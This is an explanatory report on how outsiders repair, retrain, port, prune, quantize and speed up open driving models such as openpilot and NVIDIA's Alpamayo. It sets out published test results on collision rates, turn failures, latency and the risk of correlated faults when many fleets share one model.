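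The search only requires running the system and observing the result, so the developer of a closed model could permit the same test without revealing its code. The researchers needed the code to find out why openpilot crashed, and with it they could recommend a specific repair, making the planner more cautious when perception is uncertain. They also recommended better vision in sun and rain, but making that improvement themselves would have been much harder because comma.ai distributed the neural networks only as binary files for a particular type of chip.

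### How many reported faults get repaired

Apollo and Autoware have years of public repair records. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) identified 499 bugs in the two systems, including 135 in planning and 83 in perception. Only 140 directly affected how the vehicle drove, such as its speed or lane position. Developers had explicitly labelled just five as safety or security issues, although Garcia and colleagues consider many of the driving bugs likely to be dangerous. Another 136 bugs were configuration errors, and more than half of these prevented the software from building. A large number of repairs is therefore weak evidence of safer driving.

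Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 repairs made by November 2023, 993 in Autoware and 338 in Apollo. They found that certain kinds of bug recurred. Autoware's maintainers accepted more contributions from people around the world, while Apollo's mostly accepted repairs by Baidu employees. So a company can publish its code and still do most of the repairs itself.

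Neither study shows what share of reported faults developers repaired, because both started from repairs that the maintainers had accepted and so included only repaired bugs. Chen and colleagues also left out repairs that changed more than one file. Their Autoware data contain 993 repairs but only 559 public reports, so the share can't be calculated by comparing those totals either. People apparently repaired many bugs without reporting them first.

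The closest evidence comes from automated testing. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a tool that keeps altering simulated traffic situations until the driving software misbehaves. It found 17 new bugs and one known bug in Autoware. The researchers reported all 18 to the developers, who had confirmed 8 by publication. The paper does not give the number repaired. Another 13 bugs, in a simpler driving program called Behavior Agent, were still awaiting confirmation. The tool also found three bugs in the CARLA simulator, so some simulated failures may come from the simulator rather than the driving software.

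Even a prompt repair may help only some users. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 openpilot bugs. Of these, 31% were in the code that connects openpilot to particular car models, and repairing such a bug mainly benefits the owners of that car model. Repairing one of the 26% that were in planning and control is more likely to help all users.

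### Outsiders retrain openpilot

In November 2026, Gao, Liu and colleagues at Southeast University in Nanjing reported a much deeper change to openpilot in *Lao Siji* (Chinese slang for an experienced driver). They retrained part of its driving model and came third in a competition held by NVIDIA. They tested the model on 433 scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route. The shipped openpilot model scored zero in 247 scenes, and the retrained one in about 35.

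openpilot has a large vision encoder, which turns camera images into a compact internal description, and a much smaller part that turns this description into a driving plan. Gao and colleagues froze the encoder, so that its 353 million parameters stayed exactly as comma.ai had trained them. They then added a small module that supplies the car's speed, its recent positions and its route. At first this module had no effect on the plan, so training started from openpilot's original behaviour. They trained only the module and the planning part, about 5% of all parameters.

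The model first learned from recordings of human driving, some of which showed the road from a slightly wrong position or angle to teach it to return to its path. It then drove in the simulator and recorded the situations its own mistakes led to. A program with access to the map calculated a smooth path from each position back to the proper place in the lane, and the model learned to produce that path. Where the program could not find a suitable path, training only penalised plans that came within 30 centimetres of the road edge or another vehicle. The group ran five rounds of driving and retraining.

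A separate layer of ordinary code controlled the speed. It slowed the car for bends and kept it at a distance from the vehicle ahead, using openpilot's original estimate of that vehicle's position. All the rows below include this layer, but the last one omits the limit based on the vehicle ahead and two minor rules specific to the competition.

| Zero-score scenes out of 433 | Left road or route | At-fault front collision | Other | Total |
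|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human driving | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After practice in the simulator | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| Same, without the limit for the vehicle ahead | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

Almost three quarters of the improvement came from the recordings of human driving. Practice in the simulator then removed most of the remaining steering failures but did not reduce front collisions, which stayed at 15. The last row shows how much the car depended on the speed rule and on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76.

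In other control experiments, the group left out one component at a time. Without the examples of returning to the lane, the model did little better than after training on human driving alone. Training for longer did not measurably improve the results, and training the model to imitate human drivers directly in the simulator scenes worsened its score.

The simulator driving and the training took about 34 hours on one workstation graphics card, and the final training run took about one hour. These figures exclude evaluation and presumably the many variants that failed, but a university group or small company clearly has enough computing power for this kind of work.

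Many of the 247 failures were missing abilities rather than faults in openpilot, so it would be wrong to conclude that outsiders repaired six out of seven faults. The shipped model was built for driver assistance and cannot turn at junctions. It also cannot accept a route as input, so the group could only pass it turn instructions as if the driver were signalling. Simulator practice brought the largest gains in turns, where the number of scenes in which the car left its route fell from 21 to 3.

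The figure of 35 is probably also somewhat flattering. None of the 433 scenes were in the training set, but Gao and colleagues used them to choose the training method, the speed rules and the version they submitted. The competition's private test is better evidence, as are their results in HUGSIM, another simulator, which they had not used for training or selection. In HUGSIM, the overall score rose from 0.182 to 0.460, but the score for avoiding collisions fell from 0.819 to 0.771. A stopped car causes few collisions, and openpilot as shipped often stopped partway, completing 22% of the route on average compared with 54% for the retrained model. Comparing collisions per mile might well have favoured the retrained model.

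The remaining front collisions are the most worrying for road use. Most involved crossing or oncoming traffic, or stationary vehicles. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which the human driver's timing is known, the model was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The training included no examples of slowing down, and the group did not test whether the model could learn to brake in the simulator. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve to avoid the model's car.

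Gao and colleagues also tried to preserve openpilot's existing skills by mixing in training examples with the new inputs switched off and the original model's plan as the correct answer. Leaving these examples out made no measurable difference to the score, and the group did not check whether the retrained network still drives like the original when it has no route. The experiment therefore does not show whether the retraining introduced new faults into ordinary lane-keeping.

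### Retraining Alpamayo on rare events

Failures in rare events are harder to repair because examples are scarce. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tried to get more examples from ordinary dashcam videos. These show only the view ahead, but the first Alpamayo model takes four camera views as input, so the team trained a video generator to fill in what the side cameras would have seen. They then retrained Alpamayo on the result. The team included NVIDIA researchers, so the repair was only partly done by outsiders.

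They tested the model in AlpaSim on situations such as roadworks, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex intersections.

| Additional training | Collision rate, all events | Collision rate, complex intersections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 ordinary driving examples | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary examples and NVIDIA rare events | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary examples, NVIDIA and Waymo rare events | 5.6% | 12.5% |

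Collision rates were the same whether the rare-event examples had real or generated side views, which suggests that deployers with only dashcam footage could generate the missing views. But ordinary driving examples accounted for most of the improvement, perhaps because they helped the model adapt to the test conditions.

The paper describes 53 test events, but its overall percentages look like fractions of about 18 (11.1% is 2 in 18, and 5.6% is 1 in 18). If they are, the last two rows differ by a single collision. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, zero collisions in 18 events is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, and zero in 53 with a rate of up to about 6%.

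Liu and colleagues found a plausible cause for the setback from the Waymo data. NVIDIA's rare events included 62 cases in which a police officer or construction worker directed traffic, and Waymo's included none. The Waymo examples mostly showed regular intersections, so they may have weakened what the model had learned about irregular ones. But the same data slightly raised the model's driving scores in scenes with cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks. A deployer who retrains a shared model on local footage could likewise improve it in some situations and make it worse in others, and would have to test both to notice.

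This repair also took much more computing than Lao Siji. Training the video generator took 32 data-centre chips about 96 hours, roughly 90 times as many chip-hours as Lao Siji, not counting the retraining of Alpamayo.

### What outsiders can repair without the training data

The research group KE:SAI says in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an account of its own fully open driving model, that publishing weights without the training data and recipe slows repair. Its example is the first Alpamayo model, whose recipe and 80,000 hours of training data NVIDIA kept private. Outsiders can train the model further, but they cannot easily tell whether a failure comes from missing examples or from how NVIDIA trained it.

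A well-known fault in driving models is relying too heavily on the car's current speed. In most driving data, that speed closely predicts the car's speed a moment later. A model that receives it as an input can learn to rely on it and make too little use of what is happening on the road, so it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI addresses this through the order of training. The model first learns to interpret camera images without speed as an input. It receives the speed only when it starts learning to plan, and points along its route only in the last stage. Someone who has only the finished weights of another model can try to correct the fault with further training, but cannot change the order in which the model was originally trained.

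The group published its code, its weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including those that failed. Retraining the whole 68-million-parameter model takes less than a day on a single machine with eight data-centre chips. The model scores higher in AlpaSim than the first Alpamayo model and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, which are both more than a hundred times larger. KE:SAI has an obvious interest in recommending full openness, but the small amount of computing needed for retraining supports its case.

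Lao Siji is evidence on the other side, because Gao and colleagues improved openpilot without repeating comma.ai's training. A KE:SAI model with extra training in the simulator scored zero in 63 of the same 433 scenes, compared with 35 for Lao Siji. Lao Siji's advantage came from the speed rule and openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead, since the two models scored about the same when the simulated car followed their plans directly. Having the weights seems to be enough to teach a model to steer along a route. Gao and colleagues left the vision encoder frozen, so their work does not show that outsiders could correct a model that fails to detect something.

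Even KE:SAI's fully open model depends on NVIDIA's permission, because about 1,650 of its 1,800 hours of training video come from NVIDIA's public dataset, whose licence is revocable.

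## Fitting a shared model to other vehicles and cheaper computers

Most deployers have to adapt a shared model, even one with no faults, because their vehicles differ from those its publisher used. A company that builds a cheap delivery van may use fewer cameras than NVIDIA's cars, mount them at different heights and drive on different kinds of road. If the model is too large or too slow for the van's computer, the company may also shrink it. Moving the model to a different vehicle and shrinking it can each raise the failure rate, and the publisher's test results don't show by how much.

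### Different cameras and missing sensors

One clue to the distance of a car ahead is how far below the horizon its tyres touch the road. On flat ground, a camera at height h sees that point at an angle θ below the horizon, and

distance = h ÷ tan θ

A model that learned from cameras 1.5 metres above the road associates each angle below the horizon with a distance. If the deployer mounts the camera at 1.2 metres, a car 30 metres away appears at the angle the model learned to associate with 37.5 metres. A model that relied on this clue alone would place the car 25% too far away and might brake late. If the camera points one degree too far to one side, everything 50 metres ahead appears almost 90 centimetres out of place, about a quarter of the width of a lane.

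Real models also use other clues, such as the apparent size of cars, and some can allow for a new camera position. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* uses the measured position and angle of each camera, so a deployer can enter new values. The first Alpamayo model seems to have no such input, so it can only infer where the cameras are from their pictures. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs as pictures from four cameras (front, front zoom, left and right), a text prompt and the car's recent path.

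Alpamayo does not use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so a van without lidar can supply all the model's inputs. But a more expensive vehicle may use lidar in an independent check that stops the vehicle when the model is wrong, and a deployer using the van would have to omit that check or build a weaker one. A perception model trained on camera and lidar data together is harder to adapt because it relies on measured distances. A deployer without lidar would have to retrain it to estimate those distances from camera images.

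### Ordinary turns in unfamiliar places

In November 2026 the university group behind Lao Siji published *LaWanle* (Chinese slang for "utterly awful"; Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well driving models perform outside the conditions their developers worked with. The group tested six published models and its own retrained version of openpilot on 269 ordinary left and right turns, with 57 from AlpaSim, 99 from HUGSIM and 113 from Odyssey, a third simulator of the same kind. In HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts.

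A model failed a turn if it left the road, caused a collision, did not take the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking did not count as a failure. In the table, "home" marks the simulator where a model's developers trained it or reported its results.

| Turns passed (95% interval) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% (52–78), home | 28% (19–38) | 42% (25–58) |
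| garage | 54% (40–69), home | 41% (32–50) | 51% (34–67) |
| openpilot, retrained | 76% (65–86), home | 56% (47–65) | 47% (31–62) |
| WA-JEPA | 9% (2–18) | 33% (24–43) | 68% (51–83), home |
| DrivoR | 13% (3–24) | 38% (27–49) | 54% (35–72), home |
| UniAD | 4% (0–11) | 9% (4–15) | 57% (42–72) |
| AutoVLA | 19% (7–30) | 13% (6–20) | 42% (28–55) |
| Recorded human drive | 100% (94–100) | 89% (83–95) | 88% (80–95) |

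The five models with a home simulator passed an average of 64% of the turns there, but only 36% in the other two simulators. Some of the gap could arise because each simulator has different turns, but that can't explain the results in AlpaSim. On the same turns, the three models with AlpaSim as their home simulator each passed at least 54%, and the other four at most 19%. Developers may also have chosen the version of their model that scored best in its home simulator, which would inflate that score. For garage, a small model published by KE:SAI, the home advantage could be due to chance.

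Alpamayo's 66% seems more likely to come from familiarity with the general look of NVIDIA's recordings, including the roads and camera quality, than from memorised streets. The model was trained on recordings from the same collection as AlpaSim's scenes, but 46 of the 57 turns are in recordings that NVIDIA kept out of the training set. The other 11 cannot be checked. Alpamayo's results in HUGSIM also varied with the source of the scenes. It passed 58% of starts in scenes recorded by Waymo and 1.5% in scenes from the nuScenes dataset, although the nuScenes scenes cover just two junctions.

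Gao and colleagues tried to match the cameras each model was trained with, so their results measure how the models handle new places and simulators more than new cameras. In HUGSIM they rendered images from each model's training camera positions, and Alpamayo still passed only 42% of starts. In Odyssey they had to construct Alpamayo's views by rotating images from other cameras, which left up to 40% of its wide-angle view black. The missing image area may partly explain its poor result there.

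The group tested whether three other models drive better with cameras in the positions used in training. It replaced HUGSIM's standard cameras with ones in those positions and compared the overall HUGSIM scores, which run from 0 to 1. The score changed by +0.002 for WA-JEPA, +0.007 for UniAD and −0.032 for DrivoR. Only DrivoR's slight drop is too large to be chance, so a different camera layout need not do much harm. But the HUGSIM score depends mainly on how a car reacts to scripted traffic and would barely change if a model lost steering ability. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46, although one passes 68% of the turns and the other 51%.

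### How each model fails

The models failed in very different ways, which the average pass rates don't show. UniAD mostly left the road. WA-JEPA and DrivoR often drove straight on when they should have turned. Alpamayo 1.5 tended to stall, in 30% of HUGSIM starts and 16% of AlpaSim turns. In Odyssey it failed to reach 28% of the turns, in many cases probably because it had left the route at an earlier junction. A van that stops in a junction endangers different people from one that mounts the pavement, and a deployer would need different safeguards for each.

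WA-JEPA's failures show how a model can seem to have an ability it lacks. It accepts a command to turn left or right, but switching the command at T-junctions moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree. In its training data, the pictures and the car's recent motion almost always showed where the human driver was going, so the model never had to learn to use the command. On a delivery route, the flaw would stay hidden until the van reached a point where it could go more than one way.

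A test on recorded footage would have missed most of these failures. In NAVSIM, a widely used test, models plan from positions that a human driver reached. Four of the published models planned 86% to 95% of NAVSIM turns successfully, but passed 9% to 68% when they had to drive the turns themselves.

The failures often began with a small error inside the junction. Gao and colleagues tested three models on turns they normally passed, rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When rotated in the more harmful direction, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, the retrained openpilot 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. On 71 failed turns, the group also rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction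 rescued 3. A badly aimed camera could plausibly cause errors of a degree or two, but the experiments rotated the car and the plans, not the camera.

### Steering and maps

How well a car follows a model's plan also depends on the vehicle's steering. The retrained openpilot completed all 12 selected Odyssey turns with that simulator's own steering controller, the software that makes the car follow the planned path, but only 6 with a controller like AlpaSim's. The second controller carried out more of each steering correction, so the car cut corners. A van with a longer wheelbase or slower steering than the publisher's car could have similar trouble even with the same weights and cameras.

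Cheap vehicles may also have cheaper maps. Odyssey gives models a route along the road that can be metres away from the correct lane at corners. After extra training on how to recover from errors, one version of openpilot relied heavily on this route and completed only 2 of 12 turns that it had previously driven well. It completed 11 when the route followed the lane accurately, so testing only with a good map would have made the extra training look successful.

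Further training can nevertheless help a model in places that the training did not cover. openpilot as shipped passed 19% of turns in AlpaSim, 11% in Odyssey and 3% in HUGSIM. Retraining it only in AlpaSim raised its pass rate by 57 percentage points there and by about 45 in each of the others. But the retrained version failed about half of the turns outside AlpaSim, so a deployer who retrains a model for one town would still have to test it in the next.

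### Three ways to shrink a model

The second step is to fit the model onto a cheaper computer. Deployers can distil, prune or quantize it, and many will combine these methods.

A deployer who distils a model trains the small one (the student) on the paths that the large one (the teacher) chooses in many hours of driving video. For any situation in the video,

student's distance from a safe path ≤ teacher's distance from that path + distance between student and teacher

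Training reduces only the last term. A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies its mistakes, and an imperfect copy adds new ones. Distillation is still very attractive to a company with a small budget, because the student can work with fewer cameras. The company can record with a full set of cameras, then show the teacher all the images and the student only those from two cameras.

The inequality does not cover situations missing from the video, and a student soon meets some of these when it drives. A slight steering error takes it to a position that no human driver reached, where it has no example to follow. In the openpilot experiments, the model's pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator, when Gao and colleagues left out the training examples from its own driving. A company that distils Alpamayo from recordings alone could expect a similar weakness.

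In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the first Alpamayo model, Wang, Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA compared versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data without distillation. The largest had an average path error 11% lower than the smallest, a modest gain for fourteen times as many parameters. Other changes helped the smallest version more. Training it on 2 million video segments instead of 100,000 reduced its error by 14%, and in a separate comparison, giving it the route reduced the error by 17%. A deployer with a weak computer may therefore gain more from good data and route information than from a slightly larger model. However, path error is weak evidence of how often a model does something dangerous.

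Quantization keeps every part of the model but stores its numbers less precisely. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 4 bits, ten billion weights take up 5 gigabytes instead of 20, and the computer can read them faster. Each rounding error is small, but the vehicle's planned path depends on billions of them, so only testing can show whether they cancel out.

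Pruning removes whole parts of the network. To decide which, engineers can multiply a part's output by a factor α, which is 1 in the intact model and would be 0 if the part were gone. They then calculate how quickly the model's error L changes with α, and average the result over a set of example clips:

importance = average of |∂L/∂α|

Pruning removes the parts with the lowest estimated importance first. The estimate is based on small changes, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing a part entirely. It also depends on the clips, so a part that matters only when a police officer directs traffic will look useless if no clip shows this.

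### Pruning Alpamayo 1.5

In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (November 2026), Kim, Son and colleagues pruned Alpamayo 1.5 with six methods, removing either 24% or 30% of its parameters without retraining it. Each version drove 150 AlpaSim scenes twice. The full model had at-fault collisions in 4.0% of its runs (95% interval: 1.7% to 6.7%).

The researchers also asked each version 500 questions from LingoQA, a public test about driving videos. The full model answered 73% acceptably, while answering "yes" to every question would score 38%.

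| Pruning method | Collisions, 24% removed | Collisions, 30% removed | Questions, 24% removed | Questions, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoOP | 2.3% (0.3–4.7) | 3.7% (1.3–6.3) | 69% | 47% |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 3.0% (0.7–5.7) | 8.7% (4.7–13.0) | 34% | 6% |
| Path importance only | 3.3% (1.0–6.0) | 9.7% (5.7–14.3) | 37% | 2% |
| LLM-Pruner | 5.7% (2.7–9.3) | 14.3% (9.3–20.0) | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoning importance only | 7.3% (4.0–11.3) | 14.0% (9.0–19.7) | 30% | 27% |
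| Wanda | 14.7% (9.7–20.0) | 18.0% (12.3–24.0) | 9% | 7% |

When pruning methods removed the same share of parameters, the worst method led to six times as many collisions as the best. A deployer who knows only that a supplier has made Alpamayo "24% smaller" therefore knows little about how it will drive. Slightly more pruning can also greatly increase collisions. With Týr-the-Pruner, the model had about as few collisions as the full model when pruned by 24%, but almost three times as many when pruned by 30%.

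The researchers found that the parts of Alpamayo that matter for its written reasoning are often different from those that matter for its path, so a method that measures only one can destroy the other. Their own method, MoOP, ranks every part on both and keeps it if either rank is high. The version with 24% removed had fewer collisions than the full model, but the difference of 1.7 percentage points has an interval from −1.0 to +4.3, so it may well be due to chance.

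The results for the questions are more worrying. With 24% of its parameters removed, the Týr-the-Pruner version drove with no obvious loss of safety but did no better on the questions than always answering "yes" would. Some versions answered that there was no traffic light when one was plainly green.

In a separate set of 100 scenes with high speeds and many bends, the Týr-the-Pruner version with 30% removed left the road in 14% of runs, compared with 26.5% for the full model, and had at-fault collisions in 2%, compared with 3%. But it could answer only 6% of the questions. Someone who looked only at its driving in those scenes would have missed this and concluded that pruning had improved the model.

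Several pruned versions answered questions with fragments such as "Low" or a single digit, which suggests that they had lost some of their command of language. They may have understood more of the scene than they could express, and a car may not need to answer questions in order to drive. However, the pruned versions also drove differently in a simulated scene where a traffic light changed from green to amber and then to red. The full model, MoOP and the version pruned for path importance stopped at the line. LLM-Pruner's version slowed to walking pace only when it was almost 7 metres past the line, and the other three drove through after the light had turned amber, at between 42 and 62 km/h. AlpaSim's overall score in this study counts progress along the route and drops to zero if the car leaves the road or causes a collision. It has no penalty for running a light, so this behaviour would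 not have lowered the score unless the car hit something.

The written explanations did not reliably warn of failures either. In a scene with a stationary queue, two pruned versions produced explanations that correctly called for stopping behind the vehicle ahead, then drove into it.

### When a smaller model scores better

In the 150 scenes, the full model scored 0.75 out of 1, while the MoOP version with 24% removed scored 0.83 and the one with 30% removed scored 0.87. Both improvements over the full model are too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the models received no route instructions, while the simulator measured progress along the route the human driver had taken. A model that turned right where the human had gone straight lost points even if it drove well. Kim and colleagues show four scenes in which this lowered the full model's score.

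Such alternative routes probably explain little of the average difference, because the full model took them in 6.3% of runs and the lighter of the two pruning settings did so in 5.7%. The cause remains unclear. Unlike the simulator scores, the average path error of the MoOP versions on recorded footage got worse with pruning, rising from 0.84 metres for the full model to 0.95 and then 1.24. A deployer would remove 30% of the model based on the simulator scores alone, but might not prune it at all based on the path errors alone.

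Pruning may also disrupt the warnings that tell a driver or a backup system when the model is unsure. Some systems give a warning when the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. The full Alpamayo model gave each piece of its own written reasoning an average probability of about 84%. When Kim and colleagues had the pruned versions assess the same text, the average was 78% for MoOP and 11% for Wanda, with 24% removed in each case. A pruned model may be more confident in its own wording, but a threshold of 80% that suited the full model might still cause constant warnings with the MoOP version, even though the two have similar collision rates. The deployer would have to find a new threshold by checking which confidence levels precede real errors.

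Pruning a small model is no safer than pruning a large one. The researchers repeated part of the study with Alpamayo 2 Edge, the compact version that runs in a car. Removing about a quarter of its parameters raised its average path error from 0.92 metres to 1.20 metres with MoOP and 2.41 metres with Wanda. The tests used recorded footage, so the effect of these errors on collisions is unknown.

### What delay does to a safe plan

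A model can choose the right path too late. Wang, Luo and colleagues report a delay of 99 milliseconds from picture to plan for the first Alpamayo model on a powerful workstation chip. Kim and colleagues report 1,342 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5 in their tests, with different hardware and settings. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so

0.099 × 13.9 ≈ 1.4 metres

1.342 × 13.9 ≈ 18.6 metres

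Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Once the brakes are on, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. With the shorter delay, it stops after about 15 metres in total. With the longer one, it starts braking less than 2 metres before the child and is still going at about 47 km/h when it reaches them. The delay can almost double if the child steps out just after the camera takes a picture and the computer finishes one plan before it starts the next.

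A separate emergency brake that does not wait for the model could prevent this collision. A cheap car with a slow model depends on such a brake much more than an expensive car with a fast one.

The table gives reported delays for the Alpamayo family. "Accelerated" refers to the method in *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Jetson Thor is NVIDIA's robotics counterpart to its in-car computer.

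| Model and computer | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First Alpamayo model, workstation chip | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 accelerated, workstation chip | 151 ms | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation chip | 717 ms | 10.0 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 accelerated, Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 13.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, pruning study | 1,342 ms | 18.6 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 52.4 m |

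Even on what appears to be the same type of workstation chip, the published 10-billion-parameter model took seven times as long as the 99 milliseconds NVIDIA reports. NVIDIA's figure may come from a smaller or better optimised version, so a deployer should not assume that the downloaded model will run as fast.

Pruning reduced memory use more than delay. In the pruning study, removing 39% of the parameters with MoOP cut peak memory use from 22.5 to 14.3 gibibytes, enough to make a cheaper chip possible. It cut the delay from 1,342 to 978 milliseconds, but a car at 50 km/h still travels 13.6 metres in that time.

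### Faster computation with the same model

Li and colleagues made Alpamayo 1.5 more than four times as fast, mainly by avoiding repeated work. The model looks at the last four pictures from each camera, three of which were also in its previous input. The accelerated version reuses its calculations for those three and processes only the new one. A small helper model drafts the written reasoning several words at a time for the large model to check. The part that gradually refines the path skips half of its steps. Quantization stores most of the weights in 4 bits, but the part that produces the path keeps its full precision.

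In the researchers' tests on recorded footage, the average error of the best of six proposed paths rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres, while the error of a single path fell from 1.71 to 1.57. Quantization itself caused almost no change, moving the best-of-six error from 0.850 to 0.844 metres when the other shortcuts were already in place. That is encouraging for deployers using cheaper computers, but the result applies to one carefully designed scheme and to average errors.

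In 100 AlpaSim scenes, the accelerated model collided in 15%, compared with 19% for the unmodified model. It left the road less often (32% versus 41%) but headed the wrong way for the lane more often (51% versus 45%). A difference of four collisions in 100 scenes could easily be chance, so the test gives no good evidence that acceleration makes the model safer. Simulated rates also depend heavily on the scenes and scoring. The unmodified model collided in 19% of these scenes, but had at-fault collisions in only 4% of the pruning study's runs in the same simulator.

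Reusing old calculations to speed up the model initially raised its single-path error from 1.72 to 2.04 metres, because the old results did not exactly fit the new situation. Retraining only the part that produces the path brought the error back down to 1.73 metres, whereas retraining only the part that interprets the pictures and writes the reasoning raised it to 4.69 metres. A small company that speeds up a model this way and then retrains the wrong part could end up with a much worse model than the one it downloaded.

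Alpamayo can propose several paths for the rest of the car's software to choose from, and the first model writes a separate explanation for each. Jeon and colleagues let all the paths share one explanation and removed some unnecessary copying of data in the computer's memory. Together, the two changes reduced the delay by up to 69%, with little effect on the variety or accuracy of the paths.

A more drastic shortcut is to switch off the written reasoning, which takes 70 of NVIDIA's 99 milliseconds. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a version trained to produce only a path left the road in 17% of 75 difficult simulated scenes, compared with 11% for the version with reasoning. The rates of close encounters with other road users were 4% and 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. (NVIDIA's figure of 35% fewer close encounters, mentioned earlier, presumably comes from a later evaluation.)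 Cutting 70 milliseconds lets a car travelling at 50 km/h react one metre sooner, but a deployer who saves money this way may end up with more serious steering errors.

### What a deployer has to test again

After moving a model to a new vehicle, the deployer needs to check each camera's aim and position, then test the model in closed-loop simulation with that vehicle's steering, cameras and map. Results for each manoeuvre are more useful than one overall score, because a model with a respectable average may be unable to turn left from a side road. The deployer can then keep the vehicle off routes with such turns or retrain the model. The tests also have to include junctions from the area where the vehicle will work, since the publisher's good results elsewhere may not carry over.

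After distilling, pruning or quantizing the model, the deployer should run the large and small versions in the same scenes. These scenes should include traffic lights, people in the road and other situations where a mistake doesn't always end in a simulated collision. If the model can answer questions about a scene, asking them is an easy extra test. If the van has a warning system based on the model's confidence, the deployer should check its threshold against the new model's errors.

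If the large model has at-fault collisions in 4% of scenes and the small one in 8%, a deployer who tests each version on a separate set of scenes needs about 550 scenes per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same scenes for both versions usually reduces this number. The 150 scenes in the pruning study were enough to identify the worst methods, but a test of that size could easily miss a doubling of the collision rate.

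Any change to the model or computer also requires measuring the delay again on the computer that will be in the van, while it is hot and running all its other software. The simulator has to include that delay, because if it pauses traffic while the model runs, a plan that arrives two seconds late will look safe.

Testing each change separately helps find the cause of a problem, but the final combination needs its own test. In FlashDrive, three shortcuts increased the best-of-six path error by 0.021, 0.007 and 0.042 metres when applied one at a time. Together they increased it by 0.080 metres, slightly more than their sum of 0.070. The difference is small, but all three changes were mild. Nobody has yet tested how Alpamayo's collision rate changes when a deployer prunes the model, quantizes what remains and uses two cameras instead of four.

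## When many vehicles carry the same fault

A deployer can test its own van to learn how it is likely to fail, but the tests don't show how many other companies' vehicles would fail in the same way, because that depends on what the vehicles have in common. Sharing a model can make it far more likely that a great many vehicles are faulty at once, even if the average number of faulty vehicles stays the same.

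### The average and the spread

Suppose 20 companies each run a fleet of delivery vans, and each fleet has a 5% chance of a serious fault, such as a tendency to overlook people lying in the road. Whether or not the companies share a model,

expected number of faulty fleets = 20 × 0.05 = 1

If all 20 fleets use the same model and the fault is in its weights, either every fleet has the fault or none does. If each company trains its own model and the faults are independent, one or two faulty fleets would be unsurprising, but ten would be almost impossible.

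| Invented example | One shared model | 20 independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty fleets | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no fleet is faulty | 95% | 36% |
| Chance that at least three are faulty | 5% | 8% |
| Chance that at least ten are faulty | 5% | about 1 in 90 million |

Deployers usually adapt a shared model, which may happen to remove the fault from some fleets. But even if each fleet had a 50% chance of losing the fault this way, the chance that at least ten fleets had it would still be about 3%.

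If harm is measured only by the number of people hurt, the spread doesn't change the expected harm. It matters when failures do more damage at the same time than they would separately. A city that has to take one fleet off the road can rely on the other 19, but it has no replacement for all 20. Whether failures happen together depends largely on what triggers the fault. People rarely lie in the road, so crashes from a fault in detecting them would be scattered over months and many cities. A snowstorm or a power cut puts thousands of vehicles into the same difficult situation within an hour.

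Sharing a model also has an advantage, because engineers need to find a shared fault only once. Suppose each fault causes three crashes before engineers identify it, and they can then correct every affected vehicle immediately. The 20 independent models have one fault between them on average, so they average three crashes in total. The shared model has only a 5% chance of having a fault, so it averages 0.15 crashes. If the correction takes time, the average number of crashes during the wait is the same in both cases, so this advantage matters less the slower the correction is.

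### Two models in one vehicle

To guard against a faulty model, a carmaker could install a second model in each car and stop the car if either detects a danger. If each model misses a danger in one scene in a thousand, and the two fail independently, both miss it in only one scene in a million. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this estimate is too low even when the two development teams never communicate.

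Their argument starts from the fact that some situations are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails in scene x when a randomly chosen team has written it. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail in that scene with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all scenes, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

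P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Independence would predict E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every scene that occurs is equally difficult.

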